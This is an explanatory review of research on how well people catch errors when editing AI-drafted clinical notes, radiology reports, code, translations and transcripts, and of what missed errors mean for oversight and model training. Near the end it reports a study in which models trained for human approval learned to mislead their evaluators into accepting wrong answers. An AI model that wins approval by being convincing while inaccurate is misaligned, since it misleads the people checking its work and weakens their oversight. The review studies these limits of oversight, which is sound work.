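Omissions are more common than inventions, but each invention is more likely to be harmful. O'Kane and colleagues cite research in which the language model invented 1.47% of the sentences in its notes and omitted 3.45% of those in the transcripts. The researchers judged that 44% of the inventions and 16.7% of the omissions could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment. That comes to about six serious inventions per 1,000 note sentences and six serious omissions per 1,000 transcript sentences. Since a transcript normally has many more sentences than its note, serious omissions would outnumber serious inventions.

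Taylor and colleagues also report that physicians left 14.9% of notes exactly as the software wrote them, among the 960 notes for which the scribe's vendor could measure edits. If physicians left drafts with serious errors unedited as often as other drafts, about 0.8% of all notes (14.9% of the 5.3% with serious errors) would have gone into the record with a serious error and no edits, or about 60 notes over the two months. Physicians presumably edited drafts with serious errors more often, but some will also have edited a draft without fixing its most serious error.

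### What remains after a clinician edits the note

Clinicians correct the substance of AI-drafted notes. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, eight coders examined the edits to AI drafts from 200 visits. Clinicians changed orders for tests and procedures in 40.0% of cases, symptoms in 30.3% and prescriptions in 27.3%, but language style in only 7.2%. Some of these edits added specialist detail or expressed a diagnosis with the right degree of certainty, so not all of them corrected errors. Errors that clinicians missed also don't appear in a record of edits.

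*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* gives a rough measure of the errors left after editing. Residents edited two summaries of each patient's hospital stay, one drafted by a language model and one that a physician had written for the patient's record. Senior physicians then rated the edited summaries. They rated the two kinds equally good overall and found the edited AI drafts more complete, but also found more invented or distorted information in them. That difference was about one point on a ten-point scale, and the raters attributed many of the problems to awkward wording or events in the wrong order.

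Residents edited both kinds of draft, so the difference doesn't come from having one fewer person read the text, as it may when a hospital stops using typists. They made over 20% fewer edits to the AI summaries, even though these were longer. They may have found less to correct, but the ratings suggest that they also left some errors in because the text read well.

*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, another small study, reports an audit of 50 AI drafts, which had six omissions and one account of procedures that never took place, including the fitting of a splint. Six physicians edited the draft with the false account. Five removed it, and the least experienced one left it in. One error is far too few to estimate a catch rate, and this one was probably easier to catch than most fabrications because the patient plainly wasn't wearing a splint.

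The same audit shows how hard it is to decide what counts as an omission. When the six physicians wrote notes on those patients without AI, they left out the same items in 21 of 36 notes (58%). Either the items didn't matter much or physicians often forget them. If physicians often forget them, their own memory would be a poor check on the AI draft.

Larger trials have mainly measured time and workload. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) randomly assigned 238 physicians to one of two scribes or to their usual way of working. One scribe reduced note-writing time by 9.5%, and the other made no clear difference. Physicians in both AI groups reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", but they could report only the ones they noticed. A 2026 study of more than 1,800 scribe users, described by RheumNow, found modest time savings and half an extra patient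 visit a week.

In another randomized trial, which did assess quality, clinicians spent about 22 minutes less a day on documentation with no loss of note quality, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. That is reassuring about the notes as a whole, but a note with a high quality score can still contain a dangerous error, as can captions with a high NER score. O'Kane and colleagues found that quality scores did not consistently match clinical safety, and that AI notes tended to do better on organisation and readability than on accuracy.

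*AI scribe tools inferior to human clinician notes* compares unedited AI notes with notes written by clinicians. Thirty raters, who didn't know who or what had written each note, scored notes by 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians on five standard visits. The human notes scored higher for every visit. The clinicians worked from audio recordings and did not edit AI drafts, so the study can't show whether editing would have made the AI notes as good as the human ones.

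Healthwatch England, a patients' watchdog, found wrong drug names and diagnoses from AI scribes in British health records, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*. Clinicians presumably missed these errors, but the report doesn't give a rate.

### Code changes that nobody reversed

Programmers also review drafts by language models, and companies keep detailed records of what happens to the code afterwards. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose management had told its engineers to double their output with AI. They followed 802 developers and 196,212 proposed code changes from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average developer was proposing 2.09 times as many changes a month as in early 2025, and the company had labelled about 90% of changes as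 AI-authored.

The share of changes that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. If reviewers had begun to let through many changes that obviously broke the product, developers would probably have reverted more of them. The slight fall is therefore fairly good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

The share of code changes that developers later revert is weak evidence that people caught the errors. Developers revert a change only if they notice a fault, trace it to that change and decide to undo it instead of repairing it. The share therefore leaves out security flaws that nobody has found, faults that developers fix with a new change, and code that works but will be hard to maintain. It could also stay flat while reviewers got worse at catching errors, if AI-written changes had fewer serious faults to begin with.

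The share of code changes that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. For every 100 changes the company had made before, it now made 310, and the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, from 11 to 99. The share of changes that received a written review comment also fell, from 39% to 21%.

He and colleagues looked for other signs of missed errors. In the two weeks after an AI-authored change, the developer responsible for it was no more likely to propose a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the company's code. But the researchers couldn't check whether a fix involved the same files as the original change, and they would have missed faults that another developer fixed or that appeared after the two weeks.

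Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, while changes of all kinds rose 1.8-fold. Developers may have used the extra capacity to clear a backlog of old bugs, or they may have been fixing new ones that reviewers had let through. The company's data don't show whether the bugs were old or new.

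## What makes editors catch more?

Software that warns editors about likely errors has the largest measured effect, but that result comes from a before-and-after comparison at one hospital. Feedback from colleagues also seems to reduce errors in radiology reports, probably by a modest amount, and it costs little. Prefilled reports haven't clearly helped, and nobody seems to have tested the advice to put a report aside and reread it later.

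### Audits with feedback

Radiologists at the University of Chicago first tried auditing each other's reports in their chest section, which had six senior radiologists. Each month from September 2010 to April 2011, they checked a sample of 20 chest X-ray reports and five CT reports per radiologist for typing mistakes, bad grammar and wrong words, without looking at the images. Reviewers deducted points for errors, and the section discussed the results every two months.

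According to Diagnostic Imaging, the average score rose from 86% to 92% after the first meeting and then levelled off at 94%, so the points lost to errors fell by more than half, from 14 to 6. Reports took about an hour longer to finalise in the month after that meeting, perhaps because radiologists were proofreading more carefully. By April most of the delay had gone, and the scores were still high.

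*The Effect of an Electronic Peer-Review Auditing System* (Chung, MacMahon and colleagues, 2016) evaluated a later programme at the same hospital. Each month, anonymous colleagues from the same specialty rated ten of each radiologist's reports as good, fair or poor. After nine months, the share rated good had risen from just over 85% to just over 91%, and the share rated poor had fallen from 2.7% to 1.6% (Radiology Business, *Can mandatory peer review or new VR software improve the quality of radiology reports?*).

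Neither programme had a comparison group, so something else may have caused the improvement. Reviewers might have become more generous to their colleagues over time. People also tend to work better when they know someone is watching (the Hawthorne effect). Chung and colleagues argue that this can't have played a major role because the improvement lasted nine months. But the scoring lasted nine months too, so the radiologists knew throughout that colleagues were reading their reports. A hospital that plans to keep its audit going may not mind why people proofread more carefully, but one that stops the audit can't count on the benefit lasting.

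The hospital then installed a newer version of its dictation software, but the share of good reports barely changed, going from 91.5% to 90.3% after seven months. Chung's group suspected that the audit had left little room for improvement. But nobody measured the errors in the drafts, so the new software may have made as many mistakes as the old.

At the Medical University of South Carolina, trainees produced significantly fewer faulty reports after lectures and monthly emails about common errors, according to AuntMinnie's *ARRS*. The error rate at Mayo also fell during its audit, but neither hospital had a comparison group. A hospital could easily create one by starting an audit in half of its sections one year and in the other half the next.

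### Prefilled reports

Hospitals can also give radiologists less to dictate by using prefilled reports, which contain standard wording for the type of scan. The radiologist changes only what doesn't apply. In a study published in 2012, radiologists at Cincinnati Children's Hospital used prefilled reports for one week and worked without them the next. The number of errors per report and the time spent dictating did not differ between the two weeks.

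The hospital later adopted structured reports with more carefully prepared content for over 95% of its scans. In *Creation and Implementation of Department-Wide Structured Reports*, Hawkins, Hall and colleagues (2014) compared these reports with the audio recordings, so they could catch errors that looked correct in the text. According to AuntMinnie's *Structured radiology reports reduce error rate*, 37% of 644 structured reports still had an error, though about half of the errors were in grammar and minor punctuation. Errors of other kinds were 16% less common than in 311 reports from before the change.

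Most of the decrease was in errors that could mislead a doctor, such as standard sentences that the radiologist should have deleted. But nonsensical errors reportedly rose from 0.05 to 0.4 per report. The higher figure is hard to believe, because it would mean about 258 nonsensical errors in a sample where only about 238 reports had any errors. The comparison is also between two periods, so other changes at the hospital could explain the difference.

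Structured reporting can make reports worse. Health Imaging's *Radiology* describes a study in which two groups of trainees reported on the same cases twice, four months apart. Both groups dictated freely the first time and did equally well. The second time, one group switched to structured reporting software, and its reports were less accurate and less complete than those of the group that still dictated freely. The result may reflect that particular software.

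Filling in routine details automatically is more promising, because the editor then has fewer errors to catch. In a test described by Radiology Business, radiologists reporting on mock examinations dictated details that software could have entered. They made an average of 0.86 errors per report and left 0.26 uncorrected, a catch rate of about 70%. Dictating these details took 51 seconds per report. If the hospital's records are right, automatic entry would avoid all these errors and save time.

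### Rereading after a delay

Quint and colleagues, who audited reports at Michigan, suggested that radiologists might find more errors if they reread a report 6 to 24 hours after dictating it. Patient Safety Solutions' *More on Speech Recognition Software Errors* (2018) repeats the suggestion but cites no test of it, and none seems to have been published.

Waiting before editing could help radiologists catch errors, because they forget the wording, or make it harder, because they also forget the scan. Many physicians in Zhou and colleagues' study signed their notes a day or more after the typist returned them, but Zhou and colleagues didn't compare those notes with ones signed quickly.

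Doctors in an emergency department also can't wait until the next day for a report, and if they act on an unchecked version, the correction may come too late. For less urgent scans, a hospital could test whether waiting helps by choosing at random which reports radiologists reread immediately and which they reread the next morning.

### Software that looks for errors

Salam, Stüwe and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models for error detection in radiology reports*, put 397 errors into 100 reports and left another 20 unchanged. They then asked four language models to find the errors:

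| Model | Errors found |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% |
| GPT-4 | 83% |
| Llama 3 | 79% |
| Mixtral | 73% |

The models took an average of 10 seconds per report. GPT-4o found 95% of the numerical errors but only 76% of the contradictions between a report's findings and its conclusion. The four models each checked the same 20 clean reports and raised only one false alarm in total, when Llama 3 objected to a correct description of a spine. But 20 clean reports are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. GPT-4o raised no false alarms, yet its true rate could still be as high as 14%. Salam and colleagues also didn't count suggestions for improvement as false alarms, although a radiologist would still have to read them.

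GPT-4o did far worse on Chinese emergency reports. In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) put 127 errors into 100 of 200 reports, and GPT-4o found only 33% of the errors. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, did best with 51%, but it also raised false alarms on 16.5% of the reports. The two studies used different languages and different errors, and Salam's faulty reports had about four errors each, compared with one or two in Shen's. A model's detection rate on one set of reports is a poor guide to how it will do on another.

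DeepSeek-R1 improved a great deal after the researchers showed it six sample reports, five of them with errors explained. On a smaller set of 100 reports with 64 errors, it found 61% of the errors without the examples and 84% with them. It raised false alarms on 4% and 5% of the reports, respectively. Twelve radiologists searched the same reports, six in each condition:

| Reader | Errors found, no examples | Errors found, with examples |
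|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61% | 84% |
| Two senior radiologists | 73%, 72% | 94%, 84% |
| Two mid-level radiologists | 69%, 66% | 70%, 69% |
| Two trainees | 41%, 36% | 53%, 52% |

The radiologists in the second group found an average of 70% of the errors, compared with 59% in the first, and raised no more false alarms. Shen and colleagues don't say whether the second group read the six examples too. If they did, showing editors a few examples could be a very easy way to help them. But the two groups were different people, and six in each is too few to tell whether the examples made the difference.

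Language models have improved since these tests, so current ones would probably find more errors. But the models in both studies had only the report to work from, so even a perfect model would miss a dropped "no" if nothing else in the text contradicted the error.

### False alarms when most reports are clean

Half or more of the reports in these tests had errors, but serious errors are much rarer in practice. Let *p* be the share of reports with an error, *s* the share of faulty reports that the checker flags and *f* the share of clean reports that it flags by mistake. Then:

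**share of alarms that are right = (p × s) ÷ (p × s + (1 − p) × f)**

The table applies this to 1,000 reports and a checker that flags 84% of the faulty ones. The last row is close to the share of Mayo reports with a material error.

| Faulty reports | Correct alarms | False alarms if *f* = 5% | Share of alarms that are right | False alarms if *f* = 13% | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
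| 500 | 420 | 25 | 94% | 65 | 87% |
| 100 | 84 | 45 | 65% | 117 | 42% |
| 20 | 17 | 49 | 26% | 127 | 12% |

The 13% comes from Shen's test on 800 real reports that senior radiologists had not yet reviewed. DeepSeek-R1 flagged 207 of them, and 117 of those had a true error. The other 90 were false alarms, which is 13% of the 683 reports with no confirmed error and more than twice the 5% rate in the laboratory test. Two senior radiologists judged that 17 of the 90 false alarms could still have improved the report, for instance by making its conclusions clearer.

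A little over half of the alarms on real reports were right. The proportion was about the same in the New York check of chest X-ray reports, even though a report was flagged there only when two models agreed. Radiologists might accept that rate, but if only one alarm in four or eight were right, they would probably start to dismiss alarms without looking, including the correct ones. A hospital can lower the share of false alarms by running the checker before the senior radiologist's review, when more reports still have errors, or by limiting it to the kinds of error it rarely gets wrong.

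### Do editors make fewer errors with a checker?

A model that finds 84% of errors in a test helps patients only if radiologists act on its alarms and don't proofread less carefully because they have it. The closest thing to evidence on this comes from Wuhan, where Pan and colleagues built their detection software, RadCLARE, into the hospital's reporting system. A few seconds after a radiologist submits a report, the software lists any errors it has found in a pop-up window, and the radiologist decides whether to change the text.

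The share of finalised reports with an error fell by 80%, from 4.19% in the year before the hospital introduced the software to 0.85% in the following 16 months. The fall was similar for X-rays, CT and MRI. Several radiologists said the alerts had also made them more careful, and 44 of the 46 who used the software were satisfied with it.

Before the change, nearly nine in ten errors were spelling mistakes, and these fell by 79%. Errors more likely to harm a patient fell by less. Reports that named the wrong side of the body fell by 62%, from 64 to 24 per 100,000.

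These totals seem to come largely from the software, but they can't be simple counts of what it flagged. In the manual check of 1,000 reports, the software wrongly flagged 58 of the roughly 494 clean ones (12%), so counting everything it flagged would have given a rate above 0.85%.

If the software did most of the counting, the totals leave out errors it can't detect. It missed 14% of errors in the manual check. If radiologists fixed 80% of the errors it could detect and none of the others, the true fall in errors would be 69%. That would still be a large improvement, bigger than any the audits achieved, but it needs to be confirmed by a study with a comparison group and an independent count of errors. Pan's group plans randomised trials, but no such trial in radiology seems to have appeared yet.

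In two controlled experiments, QE4PE and *Smarter edits?*, translators fixed a larger share of seeded errors when they were given highlighting, but it had no consistent effect on the ordinary errors in QE4PE.

### Help that reassures

Some kinds of help make people more confident without making the text better. In *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality* (2021), Zouhar, Novák and colleagues asked 52 English speakers to write messages for online forms, such as a special request to a hotel. Software translated the messages into Czech or Estonian, which the participants couldn't read. They could reword the English until they were happy with the result. In some cases they also saw a back-translation, a machine translation of the foreign text back into English.

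Back-translation raised the participants' confidence by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale. Native speakers of Czech and Estonian rated the quality of the final translations less than 0.1 points higher, which was not statistically significant. Overall, confidence and quality were only weakly correlated (0.14).

Back-translation prompted some useful changes. One participant wrote "I teach my son English", and the Czech version said that he taught his son, an Englishman. Changing "English" to "English language" fixed it. When participants who saw only a back-translation reworded a message, the translation matched their new English better by 0.33 points. But the new English matched the original message less well by 0.24 points, which offset most of the gain.

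The results were better when people only had to decide whether a translation was safe to use. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, showed 73 English speakers with little Spanish 20 translations of COVID-19 guidance, half of which had errors that made them unsafe to share. Participants decided once without help and again with one of four kinds of help, assigned at random:

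| Help | Correct decisions with help | Decisions changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Table of questions and answers | 76.5% | 7.8% |
| Back-translation | 71.6% | 7.2% |
| Explanation by a language model | 69.3% | 13.3% |
| Highlighted errors | 64.7% | 10.0% |

All but the highlights significantly improved people's decisions. The highlights marked words in the Spanish text, which the participants couldn't read, so this result is weak evidence about professional translators. For the table, software wrote two or three questions about each English text and answered them twice, once from the original and once from the back-translation. Answers that didn't match appeared in a different colour. The table made participants compare the two texts point by point, as an editor must to find an omission.

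Participants rated the language model's explanations as helpful as the table, although they made fewer correct decisions with the explanations. With most kinds of help, they were also worse at spotting bad translations than at recognising good ones. None of these people were editors, and a translator who reads both languages may get less from a back-translation. But the two studies suggest that hospitals and agencies should measure how a tool affects the finished text rather than rely on whether its users feel more confident.

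### Test errors in live work

Airports use a different method to keep baggage screeners alert. Software occasionally adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag, then reveals that it was a test. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* gives three reasons for the practice: it makes targets less rare, gives screeners feedback they would otherwise almost never get, and measures how well they detect threats. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take extra training.

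It is hard to know how much this improves the detection of real weapons, because they are so rare. The US Government Accountability Office (2016) also found that some airports had not sent all their test results to the national database, partly because of incompatible software.

Laboratory evidence is more encouraging. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for a letter T among shapes like the letter L. Only 10% of the 250 real displays contained a T. When the researchers mixed in 50 test displays that all contained one, raising the overall share to 25%, the students found more of the Ts in the real displays, with no clear increase in false alarms.

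In further experiments, the students searched for two different letters, and the benefit was mainly for the letter that appeared more often in the tests. The benefit seemed to come from making targets less rare, not from the feedback. If editing works the same way, planting misspellings would make editors better at finding misspellings but would do little to help them notice missing negatives. A hospital would need to plant the errors it most wants its radiologists to catch, such as a deleted "no" or the wrong side of the body.

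No published trial seems to have tested whether planting errors helps people catch more when they edit text as part of their normal work. Researchers have planted errors in experiments such as QE4PE, but a hospital would have to make sure that every planted error was removed before a doctor read the report. The software could remove them automatically when the radiologist signs, using its record of where they are.

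Measuring one person's catch rate would also take a while. If an editor catches about 60% of planted errors, estimating that rate to within ten percentage points would take around 90 planted errors, or about 1,800 reports if one in every 20 has a planted error. A department could get a reliable average for all its radiologists much sooner.

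## What follows for oversight that relies on people correcting AI drafts?

Organisations use human correction of AI drafts both to remove errors before anyone relies on the text and to show developers what the software got wrong. An editor who catches 60% of serious errors makes the released text much safer. But the same edits give developers a misleading picture of the software, because a draft with a missed error looks the same as one the editor rightly approved.

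### Why two reviewers catch less than expected

If one reviewer misses 10% of errors, it is tempting to assume that two will miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. The general rule, if neither reviewer introduces new errors, is:

**share of errors left = (1 − c₁) × (1 − c₂)**

Here c₁ is the first reviewer's catch rate, and c₂ is the second reviewer's catch rate on the errors the first one missed. The second rate is often much lower than the same person's rate on an unedited draft, so multiplying two reviewers' ordinary miss rates underestimates the share of errors that both miss.

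In the hospital notes that Zhou and colleagues followed, typists left 461 of 8,161 errors, or 5.6%. If the physicians had also missed 5.6% of the errors that reached them, about 26 would have remained, but 328 did. The same calculation for clinically significant errors gives about four, but 21 remained.

The physicians may have checked less carefully than the typists, or the errors that the typists left may have been harder to catch. The totals fit either explanation. If 648 of the original errors were hard to catch, and both groups caught every easy error and 29% of the hard ones they saw, the typists would have left 461 errors and the physicians 328 of those, as in the study.

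Both explanations are probably partly right. Some signed notes still contained the typists' question marks, which suggests careless checking. There is also slight evidence that harder errors accumulated, since omissions rose from 35% of the errors in the software's drafts to 38% after the typists' edits and 41% in the signed notes. To separate the two explanations, researchers could put ordinary software errors back into notes that typists had already corrected. If physicians caught nearly all of these, the low catch rate in the original study would mostly be due to the remaining errors being harder to catch.

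How a hospital should improve its checks depends on why physicians miss errors. If they are careless, they need more time or a reason to read the whole note. If the remaining errors are hard to see in the text, a third person reading the same text won't help much, and the hospital would do better to have someone compare the note with the recording.

A second check can still help. In *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), three professionals transcribed phone calls for IBM, and a fourth person then checked their transcripts, which lowered all three error rates.

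### How to estimate the errors that reviewers miss

An organisation can seed errors in its drafts and use the results to estimate how many real errors remain:

**total real errors ≈ real errors caught ÷ catch rate for seeded errors**

If an editor catches 30 of 50 seeded errors, or 60%, and also catches 120 real ones, the draft had an estimated 120 ÷ 0.6 = 200 real errors, of which 80 remain. This assumes that real errors are as easy to catch as seeded ones. If the editor catches only 40% of real errors, there were 300 of them and 180 remain.

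Another method needs no seeded errors. Two reviewers check the same draft without seeing each other's work, and the organisation counts how many errors they both found:

**total errors ≈ first reviewer's count × second reviewer's count ÷ number both found**

Suppose the first reviewer finds 60 errors and the second finds 50, including 40 of the first reviewer's 60. The second reviewer catches about two thirds of errors, so their 50 are about two thirds of the total, which makes 75. Together the reviewers found 70 different errors, so about five remain. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way.

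Together, Zhou and colleagues' two annotators found 329 errors in a sample of 33 notes, and both found 171 of them. If each found 250, the capture-recapture formula gives a total of about 365 errors, so both annotators missed about 36, or one in ten.

The estimate is too low if both reviewers tend to miss the same errors. In this example, each reviewer catches 90% of easy errors and 10% of hard ones:

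| | Actual errors | Found by each reviewer | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 70 | 63 | 56.7 |
| Hard | 30 | 3 | 0.3 |
| **Total** | **100** | **66** | **57** |

The formula gives 66 × 66 ÷ 57, or about 76 errors. The reviewers found 75 between them, so only about one seems to be left, but 25 actually remain. The estimate is too low because the reviewers tended to miss the same errors, even though neither was careless or copied the other.

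Reviewers who start from the same machine draft are especially likely to share blind spots. *Bias in the Loop* warns that agreement between people who saw the same machine suggestions can overstate the quality of their work. It cites earlier research in which people's errors were more systematic when they started from suggestions and more random when they worked alone. One of the two reviewers should therefore work from the source without seeing the draft. Seeding avoids this problem but measures only the kinds of error that someone thought to seed. If the two methods give very different estimates of missed errors, it is safer to plan for the larger one.

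### What edits reveal about the software

Suppose a model writes 10,000 drafts, 1,000 of them seriously wrong, and editors catch 60% of the wrong ones. They correct 600 and approve the other 400. A developer who counts serious corrections would conclude that the model's error rate is 6%, when it is 10%. Of the 9,400 drafts that look correct to the developer, 400, or about one in 23, would be seriously wrong.

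A constant catch rate would still let the developer track whether the model was improving. The comparison fails if a new model's errors are harder to catch:

| | Current model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with a serious error | 1,000 | 800 |
| Editors' catch rate | 60% | 40% |
| Wrong drafts corrected | 600 | 320 |
| Error rate suggested by edits | 6% | 3.2% |
| Wrong drafts approved | 400 | 480 |

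The error rate would have fallen by a fifth, but the developer would think it had almost halved. Readers would receive 20% more wrong drafts than before.

The developer could get a better estimate by having experts check a random 500 of the current model's 9,400 approved drafts against the source. If the experts caught every serious error, they would find about 21, which scales up to the missing 400. If they also caught only 60%, they would find about 13 and estimate a total of 240. Even the lower estimate would suggest that the edits had missed serious errors.

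Machine suggestions can also distort the standard developers use to judge a model. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 people label quotes from community discussions, including ones about health and vaccines. Five people labelled each quote, and a label counted if at least three chose it. People who saw a language model's suggestions accepted many of them, which changed the labels significantly. The model then scored significantly higher against those labels.

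The model hadn't changed, so the higher score was not evidence that it had improved. The new labels weren't necessarily wrong, since the task was subjective and several answers could be reasonable. The people who saw suggestions didn't work faster, but most groups felt more confident in their answers. The researchers couldn't have told from the labels or the people's confidence that the suggestions had affected the result. They knew only because they had a comparison group that worked without suggestions.

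Speech researchers ran into the same problem years earlier. In *Don't Count on ASR to Transcribe for You* (2017), Levit, Huang and colleagues explain that transcripts become biased when transcribers see a draft from speech recognition software, which makes it hard to measure whether newer software is better. *A Recorded Debating Dataset* (2017) reports that starting from the software's draft can halve transcription time at similar quality, but that less careful transcribers may leave in some of its mistakes.

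### When software learns from imperfect corrections

Developers also train software on text that people produce, and errors in that text make the software worse. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Human Transcription Quality Improvement*, had online workers transcribe audiobooks that already had a correct text. They then trained speech recognition software on ten hours of the recordings, once with the correct text and once with the workers' transcripts, in which about 6% of the words were wrong. On clear recordings, the software's word error rate was 4.83% when trained with the correct text and 5.53% when trained with the workers' transcripts, a relative increase of 14.5%.

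Sun and colleagues summarise this research as showing that each extra 1% of transcript errors raises the software's error rate by about 2%. This increase is relative, so a 5% error rate would become 5.1%.

Gao and colleagues also tried a larger model and up to 80 hours of training data, but software trained on flawed transcripts still did worse than software trained on correct ones. Collecting more edited text may therefore not solve the problem.

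Giving less weight to doubtful words may help more. Keren, Zhou and Kalinli (2024), in *Token-Weighted RNN-T for Learning from Flawed Data*, put random errors into the transcripts of 10,000 hours of Facebook videos. When 10% of the words were wrong, speech recognition software trained on the transcripts had an error rate of 27.3%, up from 23.2%. They then used another speech recognition model to score how likely each word was to be right, and gave unlikely words less weight in training. This lowered the error rate to 23.3%. When 40% of the words were wrong, the method recovered 64% of the lost accuracy.

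Gao and colleagues' workers typed from scratch, and Keren and colleagues inserted their errors at random, so neither experiment had people correct a machine draft. Errors that remain in an edited draft are often the software's own, so training on them would reinforce its mistakes. A similar model would probably also assign those errors a high probability, so weighting would do little to reduce their influence.

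Researchers have also begun to train language models on the edits users make in ordinary work. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, describe three ways to do this. Each treats a missed error differently:

- If the model learns to reproduce the edited text, the missed error becomes part of an answer it should copy.
- If the model learns to prefer the edited version to its own draft, an unedited draft teaches it nothing, because the two versions are identical.
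- If the model learns to minimise the amount of editing, an unedited draft gets the best possible score, even if it is wrong.

Misra and colleagues tested the first two methods and a combination of them on summaries of articles. A simulated user edited the training drafts either thoroughly, to meet every one of a set of hidden preferences, or partially, to meet only some of them. The table shows how much editing a thorough user still had to do afterwards, relative to the length of the draft:

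| Training method | Trained on thorough edits | Trained on partial edits |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Reproduce the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Prefer the edited version | 1.08 | 0.83 |
| Both combined | 0.21 | 0.36 |

Learning to reproduce partially edited text barely helped, though the result varied a lot between runs. Combining the two methods worked much better, even with partial edits, so incomplete corrections can still be useful for training.

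These results don't show that the method works when users miss factual errors. The hidden preferences were about style, such as using bullet points or being brief, and a language model played the user. The main measure was the amount of editing, so an unnoticed error would have counted as a success. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024), an earlier study of the same idea, also used a simulated user, and both papers leave tests with people to future work.

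A 2024 experiment shows why such tests matter. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues trained models to win human approval and asked people to judge their answers within a few minutes. Training made the models more convincing but no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for reading questions and 18 points for computer programs. The participants judged answers and didn't edit them, and current models are far more capable than the ones tested.

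Later work covers parts of the same process. Schroeder and colleagues found that people's labels move towards a model's suggestions, and Misra and colleagues found that a model can learn to need less editing. But neither study trained a model on real people's edits and then counted the errors that people missed. Until someone does, developers shouldn't treat a fall in editing as proof that a model has become more accurate.

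### Five ways to organise the checking

The table compares five designs using the same 10,000 drafts, of which 1,000 are seriously wrong. The numbers are illustrative and assume that editors catch 60% of serious errors in the drafts they read.

| Design | Wrong drafts released | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|
| Edit every draft | 400 | Tested widely in medicine, translation and captioning |
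| Answer first, then see the draft | Unknown | Independent answers tested for transcripts, but not this sequence for edited drafts |
| Review only the riskiest 2,000 drafts, which contain 700 of the errors | 580 | Tested for labels and transcripts |
| Edit every draft, then audit 500 of those approved | About 380 | Audits tested widely as a measure; feedback tested without comparison groups |
| Edit every draft, then use a checker that finds half of the remaining errors | 200, if editors act on every correct alarm | Tested for transcripts, and in radiology without a comparison group |

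Having people edit every draft is the standard arrangement, and it gives every error some chance of correction. Its weakness is that approving a draft is less work than fixing it. In *Bias in the Loop*, people who had to correct each label they marked as wrong accepted slightly more wrong labels than people who only had to mark them. An organisation could try letting reviewers flag errors for someone else to fix.

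Reviewers could write down their own answer before reading the AI's draft. For example, a doctor could note the likely diagnosis before opening an AI-drafted reply to a patient. A doctor who had written "possible diabetic emergency" would be less likely to approve a reply about a stomach bug. But doing more of the work alone uses up some of the time the draft was meant to save.

Evidence that independent answers help comes from transcription. Gao and colleagues had five people transcribe each recording without a machine draft. Software flagged poor transcripts for someone else to redo, then combined the five versions word by word. The average error rate fell from 10.9% to 4.9%, and labelling cost $6 per hour of speech, compared with about $90 for standard professional transcription. Levit and colleagues had one group propose transcripts and another choose the best. They found that the chosen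 transcripts were better for training software than transcripts based on machine drafts. This approach is affordable for transcription, but a hospital can't ask five radiologists to report on every scan.

If software selects the riskiest fifth of the drafts for review, editors have five times as long for each one. In the example above, they would have to catch 86% of the errors in the selected drafts to do as well as editors who caught 60% in all of them. The design therefore depends on how well the software selects drafts. Megagon Labs built a checker that picked out a language model's wrong labels better than the model's own uncertainty did.

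Gao and colleagues' checker flagged 5.4% of transcripts. These had 67 errors per 100 words, compared with 7.5 in the rest, partly because some workers had accidentally submitted empty or unfinished transcripts. Redoing the flagged transcripts cut the overall error rate by 22%. But most of the errors in the unflagged transcripts were wrong words. Software that selects drafts for review may be best at finding failures that a person would also have noticed.

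Auditing a sample of approved drafts is useful because it measures how many errors the editors miss and can give them feedback. It does little to protect readers directly, since in the example, auditing 500 approved drafts would remove only about 21 serious errors.

**A machine checker can help people catch errors.** Sun and colleagues gave professional transcribers a tool that predicts which words are wrong and suggests replacements. It reduced errors in their transcripts by 15.1% without slowing them down. About half of the errors in a sample of human transcripts came from mishearing, and a tool that compares the text with another transcript can help with these. A checker is likely to be less useful if the same model wrote the draft, because it may repeat its own mistakes.

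### The case for keeping human correction

People remove most errors in some settings, as the typists and physicians did in Zhou and colleagues' notes and the translation editors did at Unbabel. In the example above, even an editor who catches 60% of serious errors keeps 600 wrong drafts from reaching readers. That is a large benefit, but the editor still misses too many errors for human correction to be the only safeguard where a single mistake could kill someone.

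People can also learn things that are in neither the draft nor its source, for instance by asking the patient. Edits are useful to developers even when they miss some errors, because each correct edit shows a real failure in ordinary use. The 600 corrections in the example are evidence of what goes wrong, as long as the developer doesn't treat the other 9,400 drafts as correct.

The main argument against relying on human correction is that it can make an organisation willing to use worse software. If 3% of drafts have a serious error and editors catch 60% of them, 1.2% of the finished texts are seriously wrong. Software with a 1% error rate would do better without an editor. An organisation should therefore treat a human check as an addition to good software, not as a reason to accept drafts it would otherwise reject.

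### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), these include systems used in critical areas of education, public administration, hiring, credit scoring and medicine. A tool that drafts text is covered only if its use puts it in a high-risk category, so ordinary captioning software probably isn't covered.

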